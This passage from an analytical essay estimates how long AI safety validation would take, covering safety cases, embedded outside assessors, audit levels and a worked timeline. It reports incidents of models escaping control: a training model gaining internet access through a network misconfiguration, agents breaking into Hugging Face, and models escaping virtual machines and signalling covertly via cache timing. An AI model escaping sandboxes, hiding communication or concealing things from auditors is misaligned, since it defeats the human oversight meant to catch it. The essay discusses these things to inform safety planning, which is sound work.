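4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
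5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses all the runs that depend on it.

The team can do much of the writing while it prepares the run, but there may be a lot to write. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and said a complete one could easily be hundreds of pages long. The dissent report, the reply and the review have to be done in order, but they might take only days or weeks if the reviewers make time for them.

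Pauses could add more time to validation than paperwork. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A run might then have to stop because its test results had become hard to trust, even if the model had done nothing wrong.

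These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A company would need further evidence before deploying the model internally or externally. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow its releases.

The company would also have to repeat the work as models improved. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year's expected gains from better tools and prompts, and for extra training that uses up to 10% as much computing as the model's initial training. The developer has to write a new case if either the gains or the extra training exceed these limits.

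InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold.

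### Outside assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with a researcher from another non-profit. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

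On 12 September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions bear directly on whether a company could put a model in charge of developing its successor.

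METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity. Transluce, a non-profit lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. It plans a follow-up in early 2027, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's estimate that this will take about eight weeks. If both reviews go ahead, Transluce will spend about 14 weeks on one company's alignment tests.

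Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the assessors won't have an employee's access, and that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can refuse requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

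Four months inside a company is much better than six days, but the assessors could still miss whatever the company doesn't show them, deliberately or not. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Stronger audits would take longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels:

| Level of assurance | Time | What auditors can detect | When it might be feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
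|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | a few weeks to a small number of months | dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | already |
| Moderate | at least several months | careless safety work, selective reporting of good results | early to mid-2026 |
| High | several years | most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | continuous | active attempts to deceive auditors | uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

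Much of the extra time at the upper levels is spent catching companies that hide things. A company that only has to convince itself can skip that work, and the "several years" describes a continuing engagement, not the time needed to reach a first verdict. The second level, with months of direct evidence, is therefore a better guide to how long one serious validation attempt would take. But the company still needs methods for catching a model that conceals something, because the model may not be candid even if the managers are.

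### What AI labour could speed up

AI agents already do some of this work well. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. Engadget reports that the models found ways to escape from virtual machines, which separate a program from the computer it runs on. They also found that agents could pass messages to each other by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the holes in several virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

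An escape is easy to verify because the agent either gets out or doesn't. Engineers can ignore the failed attempts and fix the hole that a successful one reveals. AI labour should save a lot of time on tasks like this, though failing to find holes is weaker evidence that none exist.

Judging what other agents were trying to do is harder. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. People had to decide which parts to believe, and they had six days on site. Better models may match human researchers, but a company would need evidence of that before relying on them to validate something dangerous.

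Human checking can use up much of the time that agents save. Suppose agents do 48 months of human work ten times as fast, in 4.8 months, and people then redo a quarter of it at the old speed. The redone part takes 12 months, so the total is 16.8 months, which is less than three times as fast as people working alone.

Automated checks also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. If a company had no computing power to spare, a job that took 100 days would take about 120 with this monitoring.

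### An illustrative estimate

This estimate is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured the inputs for AI. The earlier example starts with a 60-month validation, the same length as the invented heart pump's evidence time. AI labour speeds up 48 months of the work tenfold and leaves 12 months of serial work unchanged, so one complete attempt takes 16.8 months. If the system fails, the company has to repair it and try again. If each attempt fails with probability *f*, regardless of earlier results, and each new attempt repeats everything, the expected number of attempts is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). A one-half chance of failure therefore means two attempts on average, or 33.6 months.

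The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | One attempt | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.8 months | 33.6 months |
| speed-up of 5 times | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| speed-up of 20 times | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| speed-up of 100 times | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 6 months of serial work | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 24 months of serial work | 28.8 | 57.6 |
| one-quarter chance of failure | 16.8 | 22.4 |
| three-quarters chance of failure | 16.8 | 67.2 |
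| each repeat covers only half the work | 16.8, then 8.4 | 25.2 |

Over these ranges, the chance of failure affects the expected total most, followed by the amount of serial work. Halving or doubling the speed-up changes the total much less, and even infinitely fast AI labour would leave 24 months. Changes in the speed-up matter more when it is small. Without any speed-up, the expected total would be 120 months, so the first tenfold gain saves more than seven years and the next tenfold gain saves less than nine months.

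The total time can also vary widely around the average. If each attempt has a one-half chance of failing, the company has a 50% chance of finishing within 16.8 months, 75% within 33.6 months and 87.5% within 50.4 months. A company that would accept at most a 20% chance of an overrun has to allow for three attempts, which take more than four years.

Neither a single attempt nor the expected total fits within a twelve-month lead. The company would have to cut the serial work from 12 months to 7.2 to complete a single attempt in a year, and to about five weeks to bring the expected total down to a year.

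Each input is open to challenge. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is one failure in two, but two models are far too few to establish a rate. A good repair should also make the next failure less likely. But a company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that is better at the test and no safer, the same problem that Littlewood and Wright found with repeated tests of reactor software.

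A repeat may also take less time than a full attempt. OpenAI hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning, which would avoid repeating the earliest and largest part of the training. It would still have to repeat most of the behavioural tests afterwards. An attempt that fails partway through also takes less time, because the rest of it isn't run. If every failure came at the halfway point, the expected total would fall to 25.2 months.

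But the estimate leaves out repair time, which would lengthen it. With a one-half chance of failure, the company should expect one repair on average. If that repair took as long as GE expected to spend on its engine seal, about ten months, the total would rise to 43.6 months.

The 60-month figure is the weakest input because it comes from a device that had to wait for patients. If AI validation needs half as much of both kinds of work, every total in the table that uses those proportions halves.

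Someone who distrusts the figure can start from current AI practice instead. Apollo Research's assessment will take four months. If that were a complete validation attempt and each attempt had a 50% chance of failing, the expected total would be eight months, and three attempts would take a year. But Apollo Research describes its work as a pilot, and it covers only subversion, not the many other ways a system could cause a disaster, so eight months is better read as an optimistic estimate. It is less than a quarter of 33.6 months, mainly because the two starting points assume very different amounts of evidence.

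### The steps that resist acceleration

More AI labour would help least with these steps:

- **Long runs.** If an agent goes wrong only after working for three months, testers have to let it work for three months, unless they can make that time pass faster in a simulation they trust.
- **Limited real use.** OpenAI found useful tests by watching a model fail inside the company. People, suppliers and other companies respond at their own speed, so a developer that wants to see those responses has to wait for them.
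- **Retraining.** After a failure, engineers have to find the cause, train the model again and repeat the tests in that order. More computers shorten each step but don't remove the order.
- **Human decisions.** Someone has to read the dissent report, weigh the reply and decide whether to use a veto. AI summaries could help, but reviewers who approve a case they haven't understood add no assurance.
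- **Methods that nobody has invented.** A company can't schedule a breakthrough in predicting what a model will do outside its tests.

The developer can shorten the wait for some of these steps by starting them early. Sixty-five days passed between Altman's promise of access and the announcement of the four assessors, longer than Transluce's six-week pilot. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. A developer that settled those terms before it had a dangerous model would avoid that delay when time mattered most.
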